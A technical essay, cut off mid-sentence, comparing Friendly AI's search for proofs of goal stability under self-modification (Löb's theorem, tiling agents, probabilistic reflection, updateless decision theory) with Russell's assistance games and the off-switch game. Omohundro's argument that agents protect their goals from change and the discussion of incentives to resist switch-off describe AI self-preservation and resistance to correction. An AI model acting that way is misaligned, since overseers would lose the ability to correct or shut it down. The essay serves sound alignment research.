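# What Friendly AI and assistance games each set out to prove: self-modification, embedded agents and the survival of uncertainty

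## Two aims for a mathematical proof about advanced AI

Two research programmes have set out to prove mathematical theorems about AI systems more capable than the people who build them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, began the older one, Friendly AI, in 2001, and the organisation that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) carried it on. They hoped to prove that an AI which rewrites its own program will keep pursuing its original goals. The younger programme dates from 2016 and is mainly the work of Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They study assistance games, in which a machine works for a human whose preferences it does not fully know, and they want to prove that the human does well as a result. Each programme thus has its own proof target, a statement of which agents have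 which property under which assumptions.

### The vocabulary the two programmes share

An agent, in AI research, is anything that perceives and acts. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number that stands for its desirability; for a chess-playing robot, the number might be its count of wins. Since outcomes are rarely certain, an agent compares actions by their *expected utility*, the average of the possible utilities, with each one weighted by its probability:

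EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o of action a.

If a win counts as 1 and any other result as 0, a bold opening that wins 60 per cent of games has an expected utility of 0.6, and a cautious one that wins 50 per cent has an expected utility of 0.5. The robot therefore plays the bold opening.

It is not obvious that a machine should have such a function. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the usual justification to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, illustrates the problem with inconsistent preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to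 Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro also predicts, though the theorem does not show this, that a self-improving machine will look for such flaws in itself, including those that no competitor has yet exploited, and remove them where doing so takes few enough resources.

Agents also have to learn. An agent starts with a set of probabilities, called a *prior*, and revises them by *Bayesian updating*. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the new evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In Russell (2019), *Human Compatible*, a robot named Robbie tries to work out whether a woman named Harriet prefers aisle seats on a plane. Without looking at the seat map, she accepts the window seat the airline gave her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Robbie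 initially gave a probability of 0.5 to "she wants the aisle" and 0.5 to "she doesn't mind". Suppose also that the probability of accepting so readily is 0.2 for someone who wants the aisle and 0.8 for someone who doesn't mind. Robbie's new probability that she wants the aisle is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), which is 0.2. In an assistance game, the hypotheses are about the *reward parameter*, θ, the unknown quantity that determines what the human wants.

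A *formal proof* starts from axioms, which the prover assumes to be true, and derives a theorem from them using the rules of logic. For example, 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 can be proved from the definitions of the integers and of addition. Russell notes that engineers now routinely use proofs to verify chip designs before production.

*Self-modification* is any action by which an agent alters its own program, as when a chess program replaces its search routine with a faster one. The *successor* is whatever program acts afterwards, whether it is an edited copy on the same computer or runs on a new machine that the agent built. An *embedded agent* is one whose program and hardware are part of the world it acts on, such as a household robot that dusts the shelf holding its own computer. By contrast, AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, had a model of the world that included the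 361 points of a Go board but not the computer it ran on.

### Where the programmes came from

Yudkowsky's writings on Friendly AI, from 2001 to 2008, were motivated by the worry that an AI able to improve itself might soon become impossible for people to correct. Its goals would therefore have to be right beforehand and stay right through every later revision. Deciding which goals are right is a separate problem, which Yudkowsky addressed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without getting him the diamond. Yudkowsky used the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposed that an AI should serve what people want in that sense.

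*Goal stability* is the property that an agent's successors still pursue its goals. A proof of it would apply equally to machines with good goals and machines with dreadful ones, and stability would be very bad news if the goals were dreadful. Friendly AI therefore needed both a good goal and a proof that the goal lasts, and most of the mathematics went into the proof.

Engineers usually rely on testing, but one reason to want a proof here is that small risks compound. If every self-modification carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of surviving a thousand modifications. A long chain of successors therefore needs a per-step error rate too low for any feasible amount of testing to establish. From 2013 on, researchers at MIRI looked for a way to meet that standard. They soon found that a theorem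 by the logician Martin Löb prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from approving a successor as strong as itself. They also came to doubt that the usual mathematical model of an agent, which places the agent outside the world it observes, suits a machine that can edit itself.

Russell's route began in 1997, when he and two colleagues who studied how fruit flies and cockroaches move wanted to train a simulated insect by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward, but they didn't know what reward an insect seeks. While walking to the supermarket, Russell noticed his gait adjusting to the slope and the uneven paving, and realised that they should instead infer the reward from the behaviour, which they already had. He called this inverse reinforcement learning.

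As a way to build a helpful machine, inverse reinforcement learning had two faults. A robot that watched a man make coffee each morning could adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself, when it should learn that he wants coffee. The method also didn't account for people behaving differently when they know a robot is watching, as a surgeon slows down and points out mistakes when a student is in the room. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two co-authors addressed both faults in 2016 by treating the human and the machine as players in a game with a shared payoff that only the human knows. They named it *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). It is the simplest formal assistance game, and the work continued at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell heads.

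The two groups' ideas have always been closely related. In the notes to *Human Compatible*, Russell says that Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is broadly similar to his own first principle, that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. For technical work on self-improving machines, he cites MIRI.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

An informal argument for goal stability came before any theorem about it, and is still why most people in the field find the property plausible. Omohundro (2007) made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* as part of a larger claim that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model and improve themselves, and to make their goals explicit as utility functions, unless their designers counteract the tendency.

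His lecture gives the example of an agent that loves books and comes under the influence of an arsonist, who suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. Spelled out, the reasoning is that the agent predicts its successor will look after the library if it keeps its present utility function, and burn the library down if it adopts the arsonist's. It can rank these futures only by its present function, which favours books, so it declines. The same reasoning applies to almost any utility function, because a successor that maximises that function will bring about more of what the function measures than an equally capable successor that maximises something else.

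A well-known story applies the same reasoning to a person. In a version by erratio, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi, a perfect pacifist, a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing his other values. He would feel no guilt afterwards, but he refuses because he does not want his future self to do things that his present self abhors.

Omohundro admits exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to be physically stored. A function might refer to itself. For instance, if it rewards the time during which the function stored in the machine has the value zero, the machine does best by overwriting it. Or the function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to need. He thinks neither case is likely in practice. He finds a third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, more interesting.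 An agent facing an opponent may gain by changing its utility function to value revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and letting the opponent see the change, because this makes its threat credible. Mestroyer, a commenter on the Gandhi story, adds a friendlier case. Alex paints well but cares only about music, and Beth composes well but cares only about paintings. If they swap values, Alex will work hard at painting and Beth at composing, so both do better by their old standards. In the revenge and swapping cases, an agent's goals affect the world through what someone else does because of them, and the simple argument leaves out effects that don't come from the agent's own later choices.

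An agent with good reason to preserve its goals may still fail to do so because of a subtle error in the rewritten code or a misjudgement about how a cleverer successor will behave. This is why Omohundro expects machines to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves. A proof of goal stability would have to establish that the agent is competent enough to avoid such mistakes, which is only an assumption in the informal argument.

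The argument poses a problem for machines that are meant to learn what to value. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that such a machine cannot begin as a blank slate, because without motivations it would have no reason to learn, yet most of the values it could start with would lead it to prevent any further change in its values. The problem is worse for a machine that updates its values while operating, since its current values can then influence what it learns. An assistance-game machine also learns while operating, but it revises its beliefs about someone else's preferences, while its goal of satisfying those preferences stays fixed. An important question is whether that difference is enough to keep it from interfering with its own learning.

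### The statements each side would like to prove

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes the kind of theorem he wants. It would specify a machine's components, how they connect to one another and the environment, the learning algorithm inside each and the internal reward that each algorithm optimises, along with a few further conditions. Its conclusion would be that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very nearly as valuable to humans as the best behaviour that any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities could achieve. The theorem would hold however intelligent the components became.

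Russell asks only for the best achievable behaviour because optimal behaviour is almost certainly too hard to compute, even for a game like Go. He asks for high probability rather than certainty because a learning machine can always be unlucky. If it sees a roulette ball land on zero forty times in a row, it will reasonably conclude that the wheel is rigged, and occasionally it will be wrong. He also says that nobody was close to proving such a theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world.

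Russell's main warning is that a theorem is "only as good as the assumptions that go into it". An engineer who assumes a perfectly rigid beam is describing an imaginary world, and has to know when the results apply to a real one. Under a light load, a slightly flexible beam behaves almost as predicted. Under heavy compression from both ends, a tiny bend produces sideways forces that bend the beam further, and it can fail catastrophically. Russell thinks the perfectly rational human in his own theorems is a similar idealization, and probably a less accurate one.

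The two proof targets, with their assumptions, compare as follows.

| | Friendly AI | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent | A program with a definite goal, ideally an embedded agent | A program with a prior over θ and an update rule |
| What it may do | Act on the world, rewrite itself, build successors | Act, observe the human, ask, wait for the human's decision |
| What the proof assumes | The agent judges changes by its present goal and can reason reliably about its successors | The human knows θ and acts on it sensibly; the prior does not rule out the truth; the program never changes |
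| What it concludes | Goal stability: successors go on pursuing the original goal | The human does no worse with the machine than without it, and the machine has no incentive to resist a switch-off |

Goal stability alone doesn't protect people from a bad goal. The assistance-game results do connect the machine to human welfare, and a small model called the off-switch game yields *deference*, meaning that the machine lets a human decision stand. But these results rest on the *fixed-agent assumption*, that no action or event in the game can change the machine's program. Russell warns researchers not to rescue a failed safety proof by assuming that the code stays fixed. He writes that they should work on the design instead, for example by ensuring that the machine has no incentive to modify critical parts of its own code.

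Russell discusses self-improvement in about three pages. Robbie Mark I works for Harriet and, knowing its own limits, builds a more capable Robbie Mark II. If Mark I knows Harriet's preferences perfectly, it has an incentive to build that knowledge into Mark II, which will then satisfy them better. Russell says that, by the same reasoning, if Mark I is uncertain about her preferences, it should pass that uncertainty on. He concludes, "So perhaps explosions are safe after all", referring to the runaway series of ever better machines that the mathematician I. J. Good foresaw.

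Russell then retracts part of this. Mark II is by assumption more advanced than Mark I, so Mark I will be unable to answer some questions about Mark II's behaviour. He considers it a more serious problem that no one has a clear mathematical definition of what it means for a real machine to have a purpose. AlphaGo seems to have the purpose of winning, yet it plays more or less at random once it calculates that it has lost, and in other positions it makes mistakes. Its record might be identical to that of a machine built to give its opponent an exciting game. Russell thinks that talking about a robot with purpose P helps build intuition but will not produce theorems about real machines.

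The claim that an uncertain assistant would pass on its uncertainty connects the two programmes. In Russell's book, it is an intuition with two acknowledged gaps. It applies Omohundro's argument to a machine whose goal is somebody else's welfare, and it may fail where Omohundro's argument fails or for other reasons. The open questions are whether an assistance-game agent that could rewrite itself would keep its uncertainty about what people want and, if it did, whether it would continue to accept correction from them.

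## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot approve an equal successor

Russell's Robbie Mark I could not answer every question about how the more advanced Mark II would behave. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied a purer form of the same problem in a draft paper for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property *tiles* if an agent that has it does not prefer to change itself, or its successors, so as to lose it. They considered an agent that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal, and asked whether it could build a successor that follows the same rule. In the most straightforward version, it can't, because it is unable to prove that the successor's actions will be good, even if both reason from the same axioms and neither makes a mistake. This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

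In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that introduced the paper, Yudkowsky (2013) explains that the paper uses formal logic because logic has well-developed tools for reasoning about reasoning, although it describes most real environments badly. The paper also proposes that agents should satisfy the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, under which an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. A chess program that could predict every move of its successor would already play as well as the successor. An agent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, for instance by showing that the successor will check every move before making it.

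### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to assign a code number to every sentence and every proof, so that a sentence about numbers can also describe proofs. "Some number is the code of a T-proof of φ" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate as □φ. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, distinguishes □φ from T ⊢ φ, which is a statement made from outside the theory that T has a proof of φ. Because □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, it can appear inside T's own proofs.

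A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Anyone who thinks T is sound therefore accepts □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for every sentence φ. One might expect T to prove all these sentences too, since they look so modest. Löb's theorem shows that it can't, unless it is inconsistent:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

So T can prove that a proof of φ would be reliable ("if φ is provable, then φ") only if it also proves φ.

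The derivation uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to □L → φ ("if L is provable, then φ").

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. T also proves that this implication is provable. Since provability carries across implications, T proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T proves that if L is provable, it is provable that L is provable: □L → □□L. Combined with the previous line, this gives □L → □φ.
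4. By the starting assumption, □φ → φ. Hence T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. Since T has a proof of L, it proves □L as well, and line 4 then yields φ.

If φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. By the theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

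### The step the parent cannot take

Call the first agent the parent and let G be its goal. The parent takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that taking b achieves G. One of its options is to build a successor with the same goal, the same theory and the same rule, but faster hardware. Since building is an action too, the parent first has to prove that it will lead to G. Suppose that a successor which does nothing does no harm, so that only its actions matter. By inspecting the successor's design, the parent can establish:

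(1) If the successor takes b, then □(b → G).

To approve the design, it needs:

(2) If the successor takes b, then b → G.

Line (2) is enough, because once the successor has taken b, G follows. But getting from line (1) to line (2) requires □(b → G) → (b → G), meaning that if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve it. Under the Vingean principle, the parent doesn't know which b the successor will choose, so it needs this sentence for every b. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the sentence only for actions that T already proves achieve the goal.

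Suppose a parent's goal is that a water tank never overflows. Its proposed successor can only open a certain valve, and will do so only after proving in T that the valve is safe to open. If the parent has already proved this, it can approve the successor. But the approval then doesn't depend on the successor's rule, and the parent could also approve a machine that opened the valve on a coin toss.

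Now suppose that proving the valve safe would take the parent a year, and that it wants a faster successor because the successor could find the proof in an hour. The parent can prove that the successor will open the valve only if a proof of safety exists. But it can't infer that opening the valve is safe unless it first spends the year finding the proof itself. If the successor had thousands of possible actions, the parent would have to do all of the successor's reasoning in advance.

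The same obstacle applies to a successor with stronger axioms as well as to a plain copy. If a theory U includes all of T's axioms and more, U proves everything T proves. A parent that could prove in T that U is sound could therefore prove in T that T itself is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out.

### Ways round the obstacle

The easiest repair is to let the parent use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T+1 be T with every sentence of the form "if T proves φ, then φ" added as an axiom, and let T+2 extend T+1 in the same way. A parent that reasons in T+2 can approve a successor that reasons in T+1, which can in turn approve one that reasons in T, where the chain ends. Starting at T+1,000 makes the chain longer but still finite. Starting with a theory that combines every finite level doesn't help either, because the first successor must use some finite level, and only finitely many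 steps remain from there.

Each step down also loses some mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after every cut, and the player always wins in the end. PA+1 can prove this for all starting heights at once, while PA can prove it only for each particular height. A parent that reasons in PA+1 and builds a successor that reasons in PA gives up facts that it may have needed.

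To avoid running out, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory proves the next one sound. They called this a waterfall. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence fits such a definition, even though the definition looks circular because each theory's axioms mention the next theory.

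The plain waterfall is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their numbering, so T₀ can prove that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ when every index goes up by one. For a sentence φ that mentions no index, T₀ therefore proves that if T₀ proves φ, so does T₁. T₀ also proves that if T₁ proves φ, then φ. T₀ thus proves itself sound and, by Löb's theorem, proves everything.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff fixed this by adding a condition, or guard, to the axiom of Tₙ that states that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. The axiom applies only if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Any particular number is easy to check, so each theory can remove its own guard. But PA can't prove that every number passes, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent, so the argument about raising the indices fails. The guarded sequence is consistent, but Fallenstein points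 out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that it is unsound, which means that its theories prove some false sentences.

The procrastination paradox shows why no choice of guard could have prevented this. In it, an endless line of agents has the goal that someone presses a button at least once. Each agent either presses the button or builds the next agent, and it prefers to build if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. Agent 0 reasons in T₀, where it can prove that agent 1 will either press the button or act on a proof in T₁ that someone will press it later. Since T₀ proves T₁ sound, agent 0 concludes that the button gets pressed either way, and builds agent 1. Agent 1 reasons the same way about agent 2, and so on forever, so nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that somebody will. An endless line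 of agents can therefore fully trust their successors only if their theories contain falsehoods, and for some goals these falsehoods would lead the agents to fail.

At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a way to keep the theories sound by having each theory prove only that the next is consistent. Their Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that if n is not the code of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. This weaker trust still covers an important class of sentences, the Π₁ sentences, which state that every number passes some mechanical test. If a Π₁ sentence is false, some number fails the test, and PA can refute the sentence by proving that this number fails. A consistent theory that includes PA therefore never proves a false Π₁ sentence, and Tₙ can prove this about Tₙ₊₁.

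Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a Π₁ goal. The goal is that, for every time t, the world still exists at t, and in a computable world a bounded calculation can check each case. The button goal is that somebody presses the button at some time. This is not a Π₁ sentence, so these agents would have no basis for endlessly putting the task off. The construction therefore suits prohibitions but excludes many goals that require an agent to get something done.

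The line of agents also keeps most of its mathematical strength. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, which the next does not prove about itself. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, a kind of number that can be infinite but can't keep decreasing forever. The ordinals in Fallenstein's sequence never increase, so they must eventually stop changing.

The proof that the sequence is consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Some first number n would then encode the contradiction, so the axiom of Tₙ would add nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ would be PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that every theory built this way in finitely many steps is consistent, so it also proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that it was, and would therefore prove its own consistency.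 By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So anyone who accepts that ZFC is consistent should accept that T₀ is too.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the result that no computer program could list a sequence of sufficiently strong theories in which each theory is 2-consistent, a stricter condition than ordinary consistency, and proves that the next one is too. Fallenstein's method therefore can't provide that level of trust, at least for any sequence of agents that a machine could specify.

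Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, gives every agent the same theory. It adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. For each sentence φ, it also adds an axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and φ is provable, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. So if κ is positive and a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. This reduction by one keeps Löb's theorem from applying.

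These axioms are consistent if T is sound. When κ = 0 they are trivially true, because their condition fails. If they are true when κ = n, then everything provable from them is also true when κ = n, which is what the axioms require when κ = n + 1. The axioms are therefore true whatever number κ stands for, and someone outside the system can choose a value large enough for any finite number of generations. However, the conclusions of an agent inside the system depend on κ being positive, which the agent can't prove, and it isn't clear what in the world it should take κ to measure.

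*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) changes both the theory and the rule for acting. It begins with an easier problem, in which a machine builds an assistant that proves theorems but takes no actions. If the assistant reports a proof of φ, the machine learns only that φ is provable. It can ask for the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

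Weaver shows that a rule letting the machine treat "φ is provable" as permission to do whatever φ permits would be too narrow. The machine might prove "either φ is true or φ is provable" without being able to establish which half holds, even though either would be enough for it to act. Or it might prove that every case φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on is provable, without being able to prove the general statement that covers them all. Deleting every mention of provability doesn't work either. PA proves the true sentence "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent", and the deletion would turn this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

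Weaver therefore introduces a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. From φ one may always infer that φ is assertible, but the reverse inference is not an axiom, and the logic does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. These restrictions keep sentences such as "this sentence is not assertible" from producing a contradiction. The resulting system proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. Weaver adds the *box rule*, which lets a machine that may act on φ also act on "φ is assertible". When the assistant reports a proof, the machine infers that φ is assertible and can act. The cases with "either" and "every" work too, because assertibility distributes over both words.

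The trust that Löb's theorem kept out of the axioms is now in the rule for acting, and the designer must decide whether that rule is safe. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the extended system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone is not enough, because the theory made up of PA and the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, yet Weaver's extension of it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

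For a successor that acts on its own, Weaver needs something close to the earlier κ. He adds an endless list of constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each larger by one than the next. The first agent acts when it has proved G within κ₁ nested layers of "it is assertible that", and its successor needs only κ₂ layers. The first agent knows that whatever the successor proves is assertible, which adds one layer to κ₂ and gives the κ₁ it requires. Ordinary whole numbers cannot fill this list, since they would eventually fall below zero. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. He assumes without proof that his soundness result carries over to the system with these constants, and he doubts that the problem as posed has any standard solution.

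### Would a real system ever demand such proofs?

One objection is that an obstacle to finding proofs doesn't matter, because no working AI would wait for a formal proof before acting. Yudkowsky concedes that the content of the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but he defends the focus on proof for one kind of action: rewriting the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals, where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Testing leaves a separate risk at every rewrite, and these risks compound, whereas a proof fails only if its axioms are false. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they are, the risk from this source is still 1 per cent after a thousand rewrites, because every proof relies on the same axioms.

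Yudkowsky adds that early self-modification will take place inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proofs to apply. This is a good reason to want something like proof for the most dangerous rewrites, but proof doesn't remove every recurring risk. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory during any rewrite, and a proof that assumes the chip works perfectly doesn't prevent that.

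A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why anyone should expect this model to be relevant, since a self-improving AI might equally resemble the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions. If there are about ten billion equally plausible models, the commenter argued, work on any one of them will almost certainly be wasted, and it would be better to wait until the design of advanced AI becomes clearer. Yudkowsky replied that a crude formal model lets researchers say precisely what it fails to do. He compared it to describing a program that would play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That program is far from Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, but someone who couldn't describe it would be too confused about chess to build Deep Blue.

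The reply explains why a simple model can be useful, but it doesn't show that this one is. Deep Blue's designers knew their machine would have to search through chess positions, as the ideal player does, whereas nobody knew in 2013 whether advanced AI would have a part that reads proofs and approves rewrites.

Others would avoid the obstacle by keeping part of the machine fixed. Another commenter on the 2013 post proposed an AI whose goal and methods of thinking and deciding can never change, leaving only its beliefs open to revision. The commenter saw a weakness in this, because a goal has meaning only in terms of beliefs, and the beliefs do change. Weaver similarly suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 post by tiling researcher Abram Demski, accepted that the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself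 all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter preferred to study systems with a "fixed meta level", in which the learning algorithm stays the same while what it learns becomes very powerful. Such a system never has to approve a replacement for its own reasoning, but its designers have to make sure that it can't alter the fixed part or build another machine that lacks it.

Real agents also have limited time, which affects how much the obstacle hinders them. For any sentence φ and any length k, T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ" by checking the finitely many candidate proofs. If one of them proves φ, then T proves φ, and if none does, the condition is false. But the parent hoped to hand over the work of checking them all, so this helps in practice only if a much shorter argument exists.

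In 2026, Levine lists as an open problem the closely related question of how long the shortest proof of P can be when "if P is provable, then P" has a proof k symbols long. If the shortest proof of P is never much longer than k, then a parent that can show with a short proof that it should trust proofs of P could also have proved P itself with a short proof, and the obstacle is about as bad for limited agents as for ideal ones. If P can require a vastly longer proof, trust could still save a parent a great deal of work. Levine asks for an upper bound with explicit constants, for at least one standard system, that grows no faster than a fixed power of k and the length of P.

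Levine is interested in programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. If there is a proof that two FairBots both cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. So "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate" is itself provable, and by Löb's theorem it follows that they do cooperate. FairBots can make the sentence true by acting on its proof, whereas the parent with the water tank cannot make the valve safe by proving that it is. For FairBots that search only for proofs up to some maximum length, the open problem includes working out how large that maximum must be before they cooperate.

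The obstacle also depends on the agent requiring certainty. Armstrong noted in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities (cited in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025).

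## Goal stability for agents that reason with probabilities

An agent can be uncertain even about mathematics. No existing computer could work out the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π in a reasonable time, but one in ten is a sensible probability that it is a 7. Researchers call doubt that more calculation would remove *logical uncertainty*. An agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims can judge that its successor will probably choose well without proving that it always will. Armstrong argues that such an agent escapes the Löbian obstacle, based on a counterexample to the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem and a gap in the usual derivation.

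### Where the derivation breaks

If an agent assigns a probability P(φ) to a sentence φ and can also reason about P itself, the closest counterpart to "φ is provable" is "P(φ) is at least 0.99". If Löb's theorem carried over, an agent that could prove "if P(φ) is at least 0.99, then φ" could also prove φ.

The false sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample. The agent can refute it and knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that P(0 = 1) is close to 0. It can therefore prove "if P(0 = 1) is at least 0.99, then 0 = 1", because the condition is false. Yet it can't prove 0 = 1. An agent limited to proofs can't prove the corresponding statement, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because that would amount to proving its own axioms consistent.

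For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails at the step from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". The agent knows its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. If P(L) is at least 0.9901, for example, the agent can be sure that P(L) is at least 0.99, but not that it is at least 0.9901. Suppose L reads "if P(L) is at least 0.99, then φ". The derivation then yields only "if P(L) is at least 0.9901, then φ", which is weaker than L, so it can't continue.

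A version of the liar paradox, "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 0.3", shows why an agent has to remain slightly unsure of its own probabilities. If the agent gave the sentence exactly 0.3 and knew this, the sentence would be false and should get 0. If the agent gave it 0.29 and knew this, the sentence would be true and should get 1. An agent that is slightly unsure of its own probabilities can settle at 0.3 and believe there is about a 30 per cent chance that the exact figure is slightly lower.

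In principle, an agent can trust an identical successor up to a small allowance for error. If the allowance is 0.01 for the first generation and halves with each new one, the total never exceeds 0.02, no matter how many generations follow. But the agent can choose only this allowance, and can't reduce its ordinary mistakes about the world in the same way.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that probabilities with this approximate self-knowledge exist. If P(φ) lies strictly between two numbers, their agent is certain that it does. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define its own truth. The existence proof gives no practical way to compute the probabilities. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four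 co-authors introduced in 2016, gives an algorithm that treats probabilities as prices in a market. It sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. In the long run, the algorithm defers to its later probabilities. Its present probability for a sentence, conditional on its future probability for that sentence exceeding 0.9, is at least about 0.9. This guarantee holds only in the limit, and the early prices can be almost anything.

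Self-trust of this kind still has gaps. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that an agent with the self-knowledge Christiano and his co-authors describe must assign probability zero to the statement that its probabilities are coherent and that it has this self-knowledge in general, even though the statement is true.

Probabilities do not remove the procrastination paradox either, in which every agent in an endless line leaves a button for its successors to press. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) report in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the system Christiano and his co-authors built is subject to it. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a similar failure with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs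 that consult the device. The oracle can, without contradiction, give probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed even though no agent ever presses it.

### Policies that include self-modification

Results about belief don't settle whether an agent would choose to change itself. In 2025, Demski and colleagues studied this question for agents that maximise expected utility, in what they call mathematical sketches.

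Some such agents have reason to modify themselves. Suppose Omega, which predicts behavior perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, however, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees refuses. Before the toss, that agent would gain by rewriting itself so that it would pay.

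Demski and colleagues therefore study *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations, so it pays Omega without rewriting itself. An agent using a later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete *policy*, a table that lists an action for every possible observation. It picks the policy π with the highest expected utility, E(u | the agent follows π), calculated with its original probabilities.

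Some of the actions in the table may be self-modifying. For example, a delivery robot might be able to solder one of its circuits in the morning, which would force it to take the tunnel home if the evening is rainy. If its policy is "solder in the morning; take the bridge on a rainy evening", the soldering overrides the second entry, and the robot will take the tunnel on a rainy evening.

Demski and colleagues give each self-modifying action a harmless double that looks the same from outside. Here, the robot holds the soldering iron over the circuit and only pretends to use it. To find the *effective policy*, one replaces each self-modifying action with its double, changes the table to include the actions that the modification would have forced, and repeats this until no self-modification remains. For the robot, the result is "morning: pretend to solder; rainy evening: take the tunnel", which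 looks the same to an onlooker as the original policy. The definition assumes that the process always ends and gives a single answer, which excludes modifications that undo each other in a loop.

Demski and colleagues then assume *Policy Fairness*:

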